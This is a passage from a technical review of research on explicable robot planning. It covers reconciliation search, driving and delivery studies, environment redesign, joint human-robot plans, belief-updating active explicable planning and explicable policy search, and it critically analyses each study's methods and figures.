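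The team's answer is an algorithm called reconciliation search, which they built into the planner Fast Downward. (It has nothing to do with model reconciliation, which changes the person's beliefs.) It works as follows:

1. Put the starting state on a list of states to explore.
2. Take from the list the state whose plan so far has the highest predicted score.
3. If the goal holds in that state, store the plan.
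4. Generate every state that one more action can reach, and discard any new state that would take the plan over a fixed cost budget.
5. For each state that remains, find a plan that reaches the same state in $M_R^H$, measure the three distances between that plan and the robot's plan so far, predict a score from them, and add the state to the list.
6. If the search has already explored a state, put it back on the list only if the last action raised the predicted score.
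7. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

This anytime algorithm produces a usable plan early and may find better ones if it keeps running. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the designer can choose the comparison plan in step 5. It can be the beginning of an expected plan, the optimal way to reach the state in $M_R^H$, or any valid way to reach it.

Kulkarni and colleagues define an explicable plan as one that minimises cost plus distance, but the search treats cost only as a limit and looks for the highest-scoring plan within it. A designer who wants the robot to choose low-cost plans therefore has to set a low limit. A limit is easier to explain to an operator than a weight such as $\alpha$, but it ignores how much explicability each extra unit of cost adds.

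The rule in step 6 does not guarantee that the search generates every loop-free plan within the budget, although the team describes the search that way. Suppose the search first reaches the new lane with a plan that scores 0.5, then finds another plan that reaches the same state and scores 0.95. If the second plan's last action lowered its score from 1, the rule discards that plan even though it is the better one. The later book by Sreedharan and colleagues contains the same rule, so an implementation based on either text should instead compare the new score with the old score for that state.

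### A car that other drivers can make sense of

The car study used a simulated road with one self-driving car and others supposedly driven by people. The team generated 40 plans, some explicable and some not, for 16 problems. Twenty people with driving licences watched the plans and scored each action. Nineteen of them judged eight plans each and one judged seven, which gave 159 ratings, or about four per plan.

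The same people answered eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave, and the team built $M_R^H$ from the majority answers. Most participants thought, for example, that the car should stay in the centre of its lane unless it is changing lanes. The designer therefore added a precondition to "accelerate" and "slow down" that the car must not be squeezing left or right. Another answer led the designer to replace three successive waiting actions at a four-way stop with a single one. Some actions then had different names in the two models, so the designer had to match them by hand before the program could compute distances.

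The team left two questions out of $M_R^H$ because opinion on them was so divided. One asked whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to swerve from the centre of its lane. The other asked whether it should always move over for a parked emergency vehicle or only when possible, and eleven of the 20 people gave the same answer.

Leaving these questions out avoids forcing a bare majority's view on everyone, but some drivers will still expect a signal when the car swerves, and the planner cannot predict that they will be puzzled without one. Even on the questions the team kept, a minority disagreed; four people did not think the car had to stay centred. A single $M_R^H$ describes what most people expect, which may suit a car surrounded by strangers. For a car with one regular passenger, the model could be based on that passenger's own answers.

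The team compared four regression methods by $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that a model's predictions account for. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | Car | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, a weighted sum of the distances | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| AdaBoost | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Single decision tree | 0.75 | 0.40 |
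| Random forest, an average of many trees | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Kulkarni and colleagues take the 0.90 as evidence that the model predicts explicability "with a high accuracy", but they report it as a result "after training process" and don't mention holding back any plans for testing. A random forest can reproduce its own training data very closely, so we can't tell from the figure how well the model would predict scores for new plans. Holding back some of the 159 ratings at random would not have solved this problem, because all the ratings of one plan share the same three distances. The model could have learned a plan's score from two raters and then been tested on the other two raters' scores for the same plan.

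The $R^2$ figure gives some indication of how far the raters agreed. The model makes the same prediction for everyone who watched a particular plan, so disagreement between them counts as error. If the team computed $R^2$ over all 159 ratings, their disagreement can account for at most a tenth of the variation. People who disagreed about a general rule for signalling could still mostly agree on whether a particular manoeuvre made sense.

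Stronger evidence comes from a test on 13 new problems, in which the team compared the most explicable plans its search found under a high cost budget with the lowest-cost plans from Fast Downward. Ten people scored the plans, and the explicable plan had the higher average score on all 13 problems. If the two kinds of plan were equally good, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 1 in 8,000. On six problems the explicable plan cost no more than the lowest-cost one, so the robot only had to choose well among plans of equal cost. On the other seven it cost more, partly because the team had chosen to add higher-cost versions of some actions to $M_R$ so that the car could behave as people expected.

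The search also found plans with steadily higher scores as it ran, but these scores were the regression model's own predictions. The team does not report how closely they matched the scores people gave to the same plans, which would have tested the regression directly. Nor do they compare the regression with a simpler method, such as choosing the plan with the smallest unweighted sum of the three distances. The study shows that a planner with a good $M_R^H$ can produce plans people prefer to the lowest-cost ones, but it does not show how much the regression contributes.

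### A robot that carries coffee and electronics

The second study used a Fetch robot, which has one arm and a tray, to deliver parcels, devices and drinks between a kitchen, a reception and an employee's desk. The optimal plan puts a cup and a device on the tray together. The explicable plan makes separate trips so that a spilled drink can't ruin the device. A domain expert wrote both models, without using a questionnaire, and penalised risky combinations in $M_R^H$.

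The training data contained 40 samples. The team writes that it created 20 plans for each of 13 problems, but with two raters per plan that would give 520 samples, so there were probably 20 plans in all. The random forest reached an $R^2$ of 0.75, but it had far fewer plans to learn from, and it is again unclear whether the score comes from held-out data. Nine people then judged plans for eight new problems from pictures of the intermediate steps. They scored the explicable plans higher and gave the lowest scores to plans that stacked cups on top of devices. Every explicable plan had a higher plan cost than the optimal plan for the same problem.

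This domain is an odd test of explicability. In the bright room, the robot had information that the person lacked, whereas here the person knows that cups tip over and the robot's model omits this. The robot's plan is optimal only because $M_R$ has no penalty for ruining a laptop. Adding that penalty to $M_R$ would produce the separate trips without any reference to $M_R^H$. Comparing plans with human expectations is evidently useful for catching such omissions, but the participants may have given the plan low ratings because it was bad, not because they failed to understand a good plan.

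### Changing the surroundings

Sometimes the robot has no acceptable plan that people would expect. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to drive between two tables, but it can't get through and has to go round, which looks like a pointless detour. The owner can put up two barriers that visibly close the gap, so that customers expect the longer route the robot already takes.

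To decide when barriers are worth their price, the team scores a plan's inexplicability as its distance from the nearest expected plan. The robot always picks a plan with the lowest inexplicability it can achieve, and the cheapest of these if there are several. The designer has a list of possible modifications to the environment and chooses the set $\xi$ that minimises

$$\alpha \, \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}[IE] \; + \; \beta \, C(\xi) \; + \; \kappa \, T \, \mathbb{E}[c_R].$$

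$\mathbb{E}[IE]$ is the average inexplicability over the robot's tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up. $C(\xi)$ is the cost of the modifications, and $\mathbb{E}[c_R]$ is the average cost of the robot's plans. $T$ is the number of times the robot performs a task, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are weights. The last term prevents absurd solutions, such as the paper's example of a robot locked in a cage, which would be perfectly explicable but would never deliver any food.

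The three terms grow differently as the robot repeats its work. The cost of a barrier counts once, while the cost of the robot's plan counts in full every time. Inexplicability counts less each time, because surprise is assumed to wear off. The second detour counts $\gamma$ times as much as the first, the third $\gamma^2$ times as much, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten identical detours add up to about 6.5 times the first, and an endless series adds up to 10 times the first.

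The experiments use a much simpler measure of inexplicability than the 2016 work. Every action costs 1, and a plan that is $d$ steps longer than the expected one scores $e^d$. A plan that would not reach the goal in $M_R^H$ scores infinity. This measure ignores which actions a plan contains and their order, so it can't distinguish the early signal from the late one in the lane change unless $M_R^H$ rules out the late one.

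The simple measure makes the most explicable plan easy to find. The program keeps two copies of every fact, one for $M_R$ and one for $M_R^H$, and allows an action only if its preconditions hold in both. The shortest plan that meets this requirement works in both models and is as close as possible in length to the plan the person expects, so any optimal planner can find it. An outer search tries sets of modifications and solves this planning problem for each.

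For the restaurant, the team allowed barriers at six passages, which gives 64 possible designs, and set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 30$, $\kappa = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The program chose no barriers when the robot served each customer once, whether there was one booth or two, but it chose the two barriers that close the gap between the tables when the robot served the same customers ten times.

Some rough arithmetic shows why. Assume each barrier costs 1, so that two barriers add 60 to the total, and customers see a detour of four extra steps. The barriers reduce the detour's inexplicability from $e^4 \approx 54.6$ to $e^0 = 1$, a gain of 53.6. This is less than 60 for one visit, but over ten visits the gain is about 349. If every visit brought a new customer, nobody would get used to the detour and the gain would be 536.

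The team then ran larger tests on three domains from the International Planning Competition, with 20 design problems in each. They gave the imagined observer one false belief per domain. In Blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks, the observer thinks the robot can pick up several at once. In Grid, the observer thinks the robot can move diagonally. In Driverlog, the observer thinks packages can go on or off a truck wherever its driver happens to be. The figures below are averages over ten repetitions.

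| Domain | Inexplicability, before and after | Plan length, before and after | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 91.9 → 14.2 | 8.7 → 9.5 | −66% |
| Grid | 23,264 → 9,479 | 24.8 → 24.8 | −59% |
| Driverlog | 14.7 → 8.9 | 8.5 → 9.7 | −7% |

The total was bound to fall or stay the same, since the program could always choose to change nothing. The more informative result is how much it fell, and this varied widely. The enormous figures for Grid are a product of the exponential. The standard deviation there is more than three times the mean, so a few problems with long detours must account for most of the average. (For a single repetition in Grid, the team reports a 94% fall in total cost. The "before" figure seems to be a copy of the one for ten repetitions. Recomputed from the other entries, the fall is about 59%.)

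Many of these modifications leave the physical surroundings unchanged. Robots in the Grid domain could never move diagonally, so removing diagonal moves changes only what the observer believes. Kulkarni and colleagues note that in practice this may mean telling the person that such moves are impossible at certain locations. The Grid results therefore measure the value of correcting a false belief more than the value of changing the surroundings. No human observers took part, so the results don't show whether such a notice would correct the belief. In Blocksworld and Driverlog, the new rules also constrain the robot, so its plans get longer. In Driverlog, for instance, the driver must get out before anyone loads or unloads a package.

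Because of those extra steps, repetition justifies modifications only up to a point. A further Driverlog test varied the weight $\alpha$ and the number of repetitions. The program found modifications worth making for a single repetition but made none for 50, at any weight tested. The single-repetition averages for Driverlog show how this can happen. The modifications reduce inexplicability by 0.66 and lengthen the plan by 0.71 steps, which adds a cost of about 0.18 per repetition at $\kappa = 0.25$. After ten repetitions the total benefit is 4.3 and the total cost about 2. After 50, the benefit has levelled off at 6.6, while the cost has risen to about 9. The two are equal at around 35 repetitions. This limit doesn't apply to a barrier that leaves the robot's route unchanged, so repetition favours modifications that change what people expect over those that slow the robot down.

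The levelling-off depends entirely on $\gamma$, which the team chose without data on how quickly people stop being surprised. In their model, a person gets used to a robot only by being less bothered each time it behaves inexplicably. Because $M_R^H$ stays the same, a customer in the restaurant without barriers still expects the robot to come through the gap between the tables after 50 deliveries.

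## Planning when the human acts too and expectations change

The restaurant example assumed that the customer only watched the robot and that the customer's expectations stayed fixed. Neither assumption suits people who work alongside a robot. A commander who sees a rescue robot take a strange turn may send it somewhere else. After watching it avoid the same corridor three times, the commander will probably expect it to do so again.

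What people do depends on what they think the agent is trying to achieve. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, give the example of a person and an AI agent who must put out a fire with an extinguisher and a hydrant but can't talk to each other. If the agent assumes that the person will take the nearest tool, the hydrant, whatever the agent does, it goes the long way round to the extinguisher. But if the person watches the agent and adapts, the agent can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to them.

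The team tested this in a grid game where both players had to reach matching goals. They randomly assigned each of 400 online workers to play 30 games with one of five agents. The agent that took account of people's beliefs about its intentions did significantly better than the other four. In simulations, it scored 0.77 with a partner who inferred its intentions, against 0.66 for an agent that modelled only the partner's behaviour. When the simulated partner ignored intentions, however, it scored 0.58 and the other agent scored 0.63. Modelling expectations can therefore lower performance when the partner doesn't act on them.

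### Joint plans

*Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues, 2018) extends Zhang and colleagues' labelling method to tasks in which the human also takes part. A robot searches a damaged building while a human in a command centre tells it which marked location to visit next. Like the commander in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, the human has only an outdated floor plan.

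The robot plans for both of them. A composite plan is a single sequence in which each action belongs either to the human or to the robot, such as $a_1^H, a_2^R, a_3^R, a_4^H$. Only one of them acts at a time. This brings two more models into the problem: $M_H$, which the human uses to plan their own actions, and $\tilde{M}_H$, the robot's approximation of it. The robot looks for the composite plan $\pi_C$ that minimises

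$$\text{cost}(\pi_C) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi_C, \pi_C^H).$$

The robot builds $\pi_C$ from $M_R$ and $\tilde{M}_H$. The human is assumed to build the expected plan $\pi_C^H$ from $M_R^H$ and $M_H$, neither of which the robot can observe. As before, a conditional random field trained on labelled examples replaces the distance between the two plans. The sequence it labels now includes the human's actions, so the robot's left turn can make sense because of the command before it.

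The robot has no separate program for predicting the human's next action. The planner fills in the human's steps as well as its own, using $\tilde{M}_H$, and takes the result as its forecast. This is optimistic, because it assumes that the human will give whichever command suits the joint plan best. Yu and colleagues found that real people are harder to predict. In their grid game, a model that assumed people would take the shortest path to a known goal predicted 45% of their moves, whereas a neural network trained on other players' moves predicted 79%. (Some of the shortfall may come from grids with several equally short paths.)

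To guide the search, the planner adds the cost of the actions so far to an estimate $h$ of what remains. It drafts the rest of the plan by solving FF's relaxed problem and computes

$$h = (1 - \theta) \cdot N \cdot r + r,$$

where $r$ is the number of actions in the relaxed plan, $N$ is the length of the whole draft and $\theta$ is the share of its actions that the model considers explicable. Since $(1-\theta)N$ is just the number of inexplicable actions, $u$, the formula simplifies to $h = (1+u)\,r$. A draft with three inexplicable actions and four steps to go gets an estimate of 16 instead of 4.

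The penalty shrinks as the plan nears completion. With one step left, the same three actions add only 3, and at the goal they add nothing. The search therefore tends to avoid inexplicable actions early on but does not compare finished plans by explicability. The calculation also drops the weight $\alpha$, as in the 2017 algorithm. The planner improves on that algorithm by keeping every state on its list, so it can return to an earlier option if the current one does not lead to the goal.

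The forecast will often be wrong, so a controller checks it during execution:

1. If the next action in the plan belongs to the robot, carry it out.
2. If it belongs to the human, wait and see what the human does.
3. If the human does what the plan predicted, continue.
4. Otherwise, make a new plan from the current state, and pass the planner the list of actions that both have already carried out.

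Without the list in step 4, the labelling model would evaluate the new plan as if the task had just begun. The controller does not change $\tilde{M}_H$ when the human acts unexpectedly, so it can make the same wrong prediction again.

### What the search-and-rescue test measured

The team built the task as a web application. Each map had four locations to visit, two to five obstacles that the human could see, and others that only the robot could see. The robot always obeyed the latest command and took the shortest open route, and the human could change the command at any time. After each robot action, the program asked whether the action made sense. The answers from 34 runs on 16 maps supplied the training data, and the team renamed symbols to create 1,000 extra examples per problem. They don't report how many people took part.

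On four new maps, they compared the planner's joint plans with those from ordinary FF and those that arose when people commanded the robot. They expected the plans from human commands to be more explicable than FF's, because people would adapt to the robot's odd behaviour.

| | Explicable planner | FF | Human plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of explicable actions, all four maps | 0.820 | 0.672 | 0.811 |
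| Map 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Map 2 | 0.714 | 0.56 | – |
| Map 3 | 0.757 | 0.629 | – |
| Map 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | – |

The planner improved on FF on only two of the four maps. A simple average of the four scores gives 0.82 against 0.75, about half the difference in the top row, which pools all the actions. (The text puts the planner 0.1% from the human plan and 13.9% from FF, but the scores give 0.9 and 14.8 percentage points. Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019) repeat the same percentages in a shorter paper with the same title.)

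The scoring rule may also account for some of the gain. Every human action counts as explicable, which the team admits is debatable. Suppose a robot makes ten moves and three make no sense, for a score of 0.70. If the joint plan also includes four human commands, the score rises to 11/14, or 0.79, although the robot behaves as before. The team says the explicable plan resembles the human one because people tend to change their commands in this task. A planner could therefore raise its score by predicting more commands, which would mean more work for the human.

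Zakershahrak and colleagues don't state whether people or the trained model labelled the test plans. If the model did, the same model both guided the planner's search and graded the resulting plans. They leave to future work whether such plans reduce replanning or mental effort for real teams, so the experiment is better evidence that joint explicable planning is feasible than that it is beneficial.

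### Expectations that change as the robot acts

The labelling model uses earlier actions as context, but it doesn't track what the person has learned from them. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a simple kind of learning, in which people expect a robot to act roughly rationally and use the first steps of its plan to narrow down what it could do next. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) also lets the person's model of the robot change. For example, someone who sees a robot fly will expect it to fly again when that is useful, even if they didn't know before that it could.

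The main example is a robot that must fetch four valuables, A, B, C and D, from a burning building. Its supervisor expects the shortest route, which is D, C, A, B. But the robot is penalized for heat exposure, and this route runs along a long corridor next to the fire. The robot's optimal plan is C, D, A, B, which avoids the corridor but crosses a short passage near the fire on the way to A. A supervisor who has just concluded that the robot avoids fire may find that crossing confusing.

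The plan C, D, B, A costs slightly more because it also goes around the short passage. Its first step is unexpected, but it gives the supervisor a reason to expect the detour later. Hanni and Zhang call a plan chosen with such changes in expectations in mind an active explicable plan.

To find one, the robot starts with a finite set of models that the person might hold. The designer identifies $k$ features of $M_R$ that the person could misunderstand. Each combination of these features gives a candidate model, so there are $2^k$ candidates. The robot maintains a belief $b(M)$, the probability that the person currently holds model $M$.

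For each candidate model, a planner generates the plans whose cost is at most $\zeta$ times the lowest possible cost in that model. Hanni and Zhang set $\zeta$ slightly above 1. Within this threshold, cheaper plans are more likely:

$$P(\pi \mid M) \propto e^{-\beta\,(c(\pi) - c(\pi^*))}.$$

Here $c(\pi)$ is the plan's cost in $M$, $\pi^*$ is the cheapest plan in $M$, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the person expects the robot to choose cheap plans. The probability of a single action, $P(a_t \mid M)$, is the total probability of the candidate plans that begin with it from the current state. The active explicability score averages this over the models and over the $T$ steps of the plan:

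$$\mathcal{E}_A(\pi) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{M} b^t(M)\, P(a_t \mid M).$$

The robot then chooses the plan that maximises $\mathcal{E}_A(\pi) - \gamma\, c(\pi)$, where $c$ is now the cost in $M_R$ and $\gamma$ is its weight.

After every action, the belief changes according to

$$b^t(M) \propto \sum_{M'} b^{t-1}(M') \sum_{\bar{M}} P(\bar{M})\, P(M \mid M', \bar{M})\, P(a_t \mid \bar{M}).$$

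$M'$ is the model the person held before the action, and $\bar{M}$ is a temporary model that could explain the action by itself. The middle factor, $P(M \mid M', \bar{M})$, describes how a person combines the two. A stubborn person would mostly keep $M'$, while an impressionable one would switch to $\bar{M}$. Hanni and Zhang don't give the probabilities they used for this factor, although they determine how quickly expectations change. If the person simply weighs each model by how well it predicted the action, the update becomes Bayes' rule:

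$$b^t(M) = \frac{b^{t-1}(M)\, P(a_t \mid M)}{\sum_{M'} b^{t-1}(M')\, P(a_t \mid M')}.$$

### One update with numbers

Suppose the supervisor of the burning building holds one of two models. In "heat is harmless", the robot takes the shortest route. In "heat is costly", it keeps away from the fire. The robot gives these models prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

Under "heat is harmless", the supervisor expects D first with probability 0.9 and C first with probability 0.1. Under "heat is costly" the two are reversed. (With $\beta = 1$, these figures correspond to a cost difference of about 2.2, since $e^{2.2} \approx 9$.)

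The robot collects C. The probability of this was $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$, so the supervisor is surprised. The posterior probability of "heat is costly" is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.26} = 0.69.$$

The robot then collects D, which is the only sensible next step under either model. It must next choose between A, past the fire, and B, by the detour. Suppose "heat is harmless" gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and "heat is costly" again reverses them. Before the robot moved, the supervisor would have expected A with probability 0.74. The probability of B is now $0.31 \times 0.1 + 0.69 \times 0.9 = 0.65$, so the supervisor expects the detour.

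To compare whole plans, suppose they cost the robot 10, 11 and 15, and take the average probability of the two real choices as the score. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the results are:

| Plan | Cost | Score, fixed belief | Score, updated belief | Total, fixed | Total, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, A, B (cheapest) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | **−0.50** | −0.70 |
| C, D, B, A (active) | 11 | 0.26 | 0.46 | −0.84 | **−0.64** |
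| D, C, A, B (shortest route) | 15 | 0.74 | 0.81 | −0.76 | −0.69 |

A robot that assumes the supervisor's belief is fixed chooses the minimum-cost plan, while one that anticipates the update takes the detour, which adds one unit of cost. This active plan is the best choice only when $\gamma$ is between about 0.09 and 0.15. Below that range the robot should take the shortest route, and above it the minimum-cost plan. Even with updating, the shortest route is far more explicable than the active plan because it never surprises the supervisor.

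These scores use the belief the supervisor held just before each action. As printed, Hanni and Zhang's score uses $b^t$, which already takes account of the action at step $t$. Collecting C first would then score 0.65 instead of 0.26, because the supervisor's belief has already been updated to explain it. This measures how sensible the action seems in hindsight and gives too high a score to plans that start with a surprising action. An implementation meant to measure surprise should use $b^{t-1}$.

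### Cheaper and more explicable?

Hanni and Zhang hypothesised that active explicable plans could be more efficient and more explicable than ordinary explicable plans. They first tested this in a short report, *Active Explicable Planning for Human-Robot Teaming* (2021). A robot had to collect objects of different values from a grid. The observers knew that each cell it crossed cost between 0.1 and 0.7, but not the exact figure. Forty-five online workers, 15 for each plan, watched the robot and, after each action, estimated this cost and predicted the remaining steps.

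The lowest-cost plan had a cost of 18.2, compared with 21 for the active plan (15% more) and 29.4 for the ordinary explicable plan (62% more). The active plan was also closer to what participants forecast at every step. The results support both parts of the hypothesis, but the reason is less certain. The comparison starts at step 0. If that was before the first action, all three groups had seen the same thing, so updating can't explain the active plan's advantage at that step. The advantage would instead mean that the ordinary plan's fixed model, which assumed a minimal navigation cost, was a poor guess about what people believed. Participants' cost estimates rose with the active plan but stayed fairly flat with the other two.

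The full paper adds a simulated test in Blocksworld with four features that an observer could misunderstand, which gives 16 possible models. Over ten problems, the simulated observer's belief in the true model rose slowly from a uniform start, and even more slowly when up to 40% of the observations were noisy. The rise was slow because the models were so similar that each could explain every action. This shows that the update works when the observer follows the equation and the true model is among the 16.

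On four further problems, the active plan cost the same as the lowest-cost plan, so the method mainly served to choose between plans of equal cost. The two plans also had the same score in three of the problems, and in the fourth the active plan scored higher, 0.437 against 0.388. The ordinary explicable plans cost between one and two units more and scored lower on all four problems. Hanni and Zhang attribute the overlap between the active and lowest-cost plans to the small number of plans within the cost threshold.

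In the final study, 60 online workers, 20 per plan, followed a taxi that collected four of eight guests and took them to a convention centre. Distant guests (A, B, G and H) paid double. The workers learned it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but traffic was heavy.

| | Guests collected | Payoff | Active explicability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | G, C, B, F | 5.2 | 0.123 |
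| Ordinary explicable plan | G, B, A, H | −2.4 | 0.161 |
| Active explicable plan | G, C, D, E | 4.2 | 0.143 |

The ordinary explicable plan has the highest score, so this study doesn't support the claim that active plans are both lower in cost and more explicable. The active plan is a compromise between the ordinary and optimal plans. Its score is 0.018 lower than the ordinary plan's, but its payoff is 6.6 higher. Compared with the optimal plan, its score is 0.020 higher and its payoff is 1.0 lower. If payoff counts as negative cost, the active plan is the best of the three when $\gamma$ is between about 0.003 and 0.02.

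The scores in the table come from the formula, and Hanni and Zhang report no ratings of how explicable people found each taxi plan. They did measure whether people's beliefs changed. People who watched the active plan came to believe that traffic was heavy, while the ordinary explicable plan left people believing that it was light. The optimal plan produced mixed answers. The active plan also scored better on a standard questionnaire about mental workload, and the difference was clear against the optimal plan ($p = 0.016$) but less clear against the ordinary explicable one ($p = 0.064$).

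### When the true model is not on the list

Both methods assume that the human and robot share a known goal. The joint planner also needs an approximate model of the human and enough labelled runs to train on. It keeps no list of possible beliefs and replans whenever the human does something unexpected. Active explicable planning needs much more: a noisily rational human who sees every action, deterministic actions, and a finite set of models that contains both $M_R$ and $M_R^H$. Hanni and Zhang acknowledge that their measure won't work if the human and the robot draw on different sets of models. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* relies on a similar match, because it represents the robot and the user's picture of it as equivalent networks so that a program can compare them part by part.

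If $M_R$ is outside the set, the belief must still settle on a model in the set. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, explain this problem for robots that learn what a person wants. Ordinary Bayesian updating determines which hypothesis fits best without checking whether any fits well.

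Suppose the robot in the burning building turns back to the entrance because its battery is failing, and the supervisor has never considered batteries. The action has a probability of 0.002 under "heat is harmless" and 0.01 under "heat is costly". Both are very low, but Bayes' rule still raises the probability of "heat is costly" from 0.2 to 0.56 because the action is five times as likely under that model. If no candidate plan in either model begins with a return to the entrance, both probabilities are zero and the update is undefined. This is more likely when the cost threshold is only slightly above the optimum.

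*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* adds a hypothesis, $M^0$, that none of the observer's models is right. It has a low prior and gives every possible behaviour the same small probability. The paper calls an action explicable to the extent that the observer can attribute it to any model other than $M^0$. If $M^0$ has a prior of 0.05 and assigns 0.1 to each of ten possible actions, the return to the entrance raises the probability of $M^0$ to 0.59 and leaves "heat is costly" at 0.23. The robot can now predict that the supervisor will be baffled, which is more useful than confidently predicting the wrong belief.

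People seem to hold something like $M^0$. In one of the account's experiments, participants knew that a robot might have tasks other than two named goals. The robot took a roundabout route that ruled out one of those goals, and 27 of the 30 participants whose answers the team kept concluded that it was pursuing neither.

The robot can also be wrong about what the human believes. For example, the supervisor might think the robot went to C first because C is the most valuable item. The robot would then expect the supervisor to understand the detour round the fire, even though the supervisor has learned nothing about heat. Hanni and Zhang's planner can't detect this error because it predicts the person's belief from the robot's actions alone and never checks the prediction against the person's behaviour.

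Research on predicting human movement offers a way to check whether a robot's model fits the person. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), the robot estimates $\beta$, its confidence in the model, and updates the estimate after each human action. When someone swerves to avoid a spill on the floor, $\beta$ falls and the robot's predictions spread out. Ignoring a poor fit can be dangerous. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021), a simulated robot that fully trusted its model of drivers had a 25% collision rate with a distracted driver whom the model didn't cover. Bobu and colleagues use the same idea to detect when a robot can't explain a person's corrections. They warn that a rich set of hypotheses can hide the problem, because some hypothesis may fit each correction closely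 enough for the robot to mistake the mismatch for noise.

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) apply this kind of check to people's beliefs about an agent and drop the assumption that people update those beliefs rationally. In their experiment, a person teaches a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. The learner considers several models of the teacher, including some with confirmation bias, and favours those that predict the cards the teacher actually places. When it detects that the teacher is probably mistaken about what the learner knows, it tells the teacher. In a study with 30 participants, teachers chose more informative cards with this learner than with versions that had no model of the teacher's beliefs. The learner considers only biases that its designers listed in advance, so a teacher who is mistaken in some other way may still mislead it.

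## Learned policies that respect expectations and safety limits

All the planners so far compare finished plans or label their actions one at a time. A drone in gusty wind has no finished plan to compare, because the same commands can produce different flights. It chooses a policy instead, which can also produce many flights. Its commands vary continuously, so two flights that look identical to an observer will rarely contain exactly the same angles and speeds. The action distance between them, which counts shared actions, would therefore be close to 1. A planner that uses search also can't list every state that one more action can reach if there are infinitely many.

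Reinforcement learning can handle such tasks. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the result was. It learns by trial and error which policy gives a high expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones counting less. The task is a Markov decision process, whose dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $M_R$ now contains the true dynamics $T_R$ and the designer's reward $r_R$. $M_R^H$ contains the dynamics the person believes in, $T_R^H$, and the reward by which the person judges, $r^H$.

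### When feedback reflects a false belief

A robot that learns $M_R^H$ from feedback has trouble separating what the person wants from what the person believes. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood. It cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor, and an owner who doesn't know about this weakness gives it a low rating. If the learning program is designed on the assumption that the owner understands the robot, it can only interpret the low rating as a sign that the owner wants something different.

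Their method, GeReL, infers the reward and the belief together:

1. Describe the reward as a weighted sum of features of each state, and the belief as a probability distribution over next states for every state and action.
2. For a given guess about both, compute the policy that the person would expect.
3. Predict the person's rating of a demonstration by multiplying the highest possible rating by the geometric mean of the probabilities that this policy gives to the robot's actions.
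4. Adjust the guesses until the predicted ratings fit the real ones.

If the expected policy gives a robot's three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their geometric mean is 0.43 and the predicted rating is 4.3 out of 10. A single very unexpected action can therefore sharply lower the predicted rating.

The simulated test used a seven-by-seven grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. In one version, the simulated person believed that "up" moved the robot down and "down" moved it up. If the reward is at the top, this person gives low ratings when the robot chooses "up", so a learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct would conclude that the person wants the robot at the bottom. Gong and Zhang report that such methods can learn the opposite of what people want, whereas GeReL recovered the true preferences. They also ran a user study in which the robot's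 appearance misled people about what it could do.

However, GeReL has to estimate a distribution for each state-action pair. Even this small grid, with 49 states and four actions, requires 196 distributions, and a continuous task has infinitely many.

The argument also depends on the assumption that false beliefs about dynamics affect people's feedback. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 participants, most of them undergraduates. They helped an elf plan routes past cliff edges to a cookie. Each participant read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants never saw the elf walk, so the outcome of a route couldn't change their beliefs.

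The participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, by dragging points on a route to correct it, and by placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan. A program measured whether their feedback was closer to the best routes for stable ground or for slippery ground. Shaheen and colleagues found that the instructions influenced all three kinds of feedback through people's beliefs about the dynamics. Some participants may instead have guessed which route was wanted, since the text called cliff edges "completely safe" or "dangerous". To limit this, the team described the ground without telling anyone which route to choose.

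### Searching for an explicable policy

A robot that only wants to behave as expected doesn't need to know whether an expectation comes from a desire or a false belief. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), take advantage of this. They look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_R(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \lambda \, D_{KL}\big(p_R(\tau) \,\|\, p_R^H(\tau)\big).$$

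The expectation on the left is the expected return in $M_R$, and $\lambda$ sets how much explicability matters. A trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions. $p_R(\tau)$ is the probability that the robot's policy produces it, and $p_R^H(\tau)$ is the probability the person assigns to it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is the average of $\log(p_R/p_R^H)$ over the robot's trajectories. It is 0 when the two distributions match, and its negative is the explicability score.

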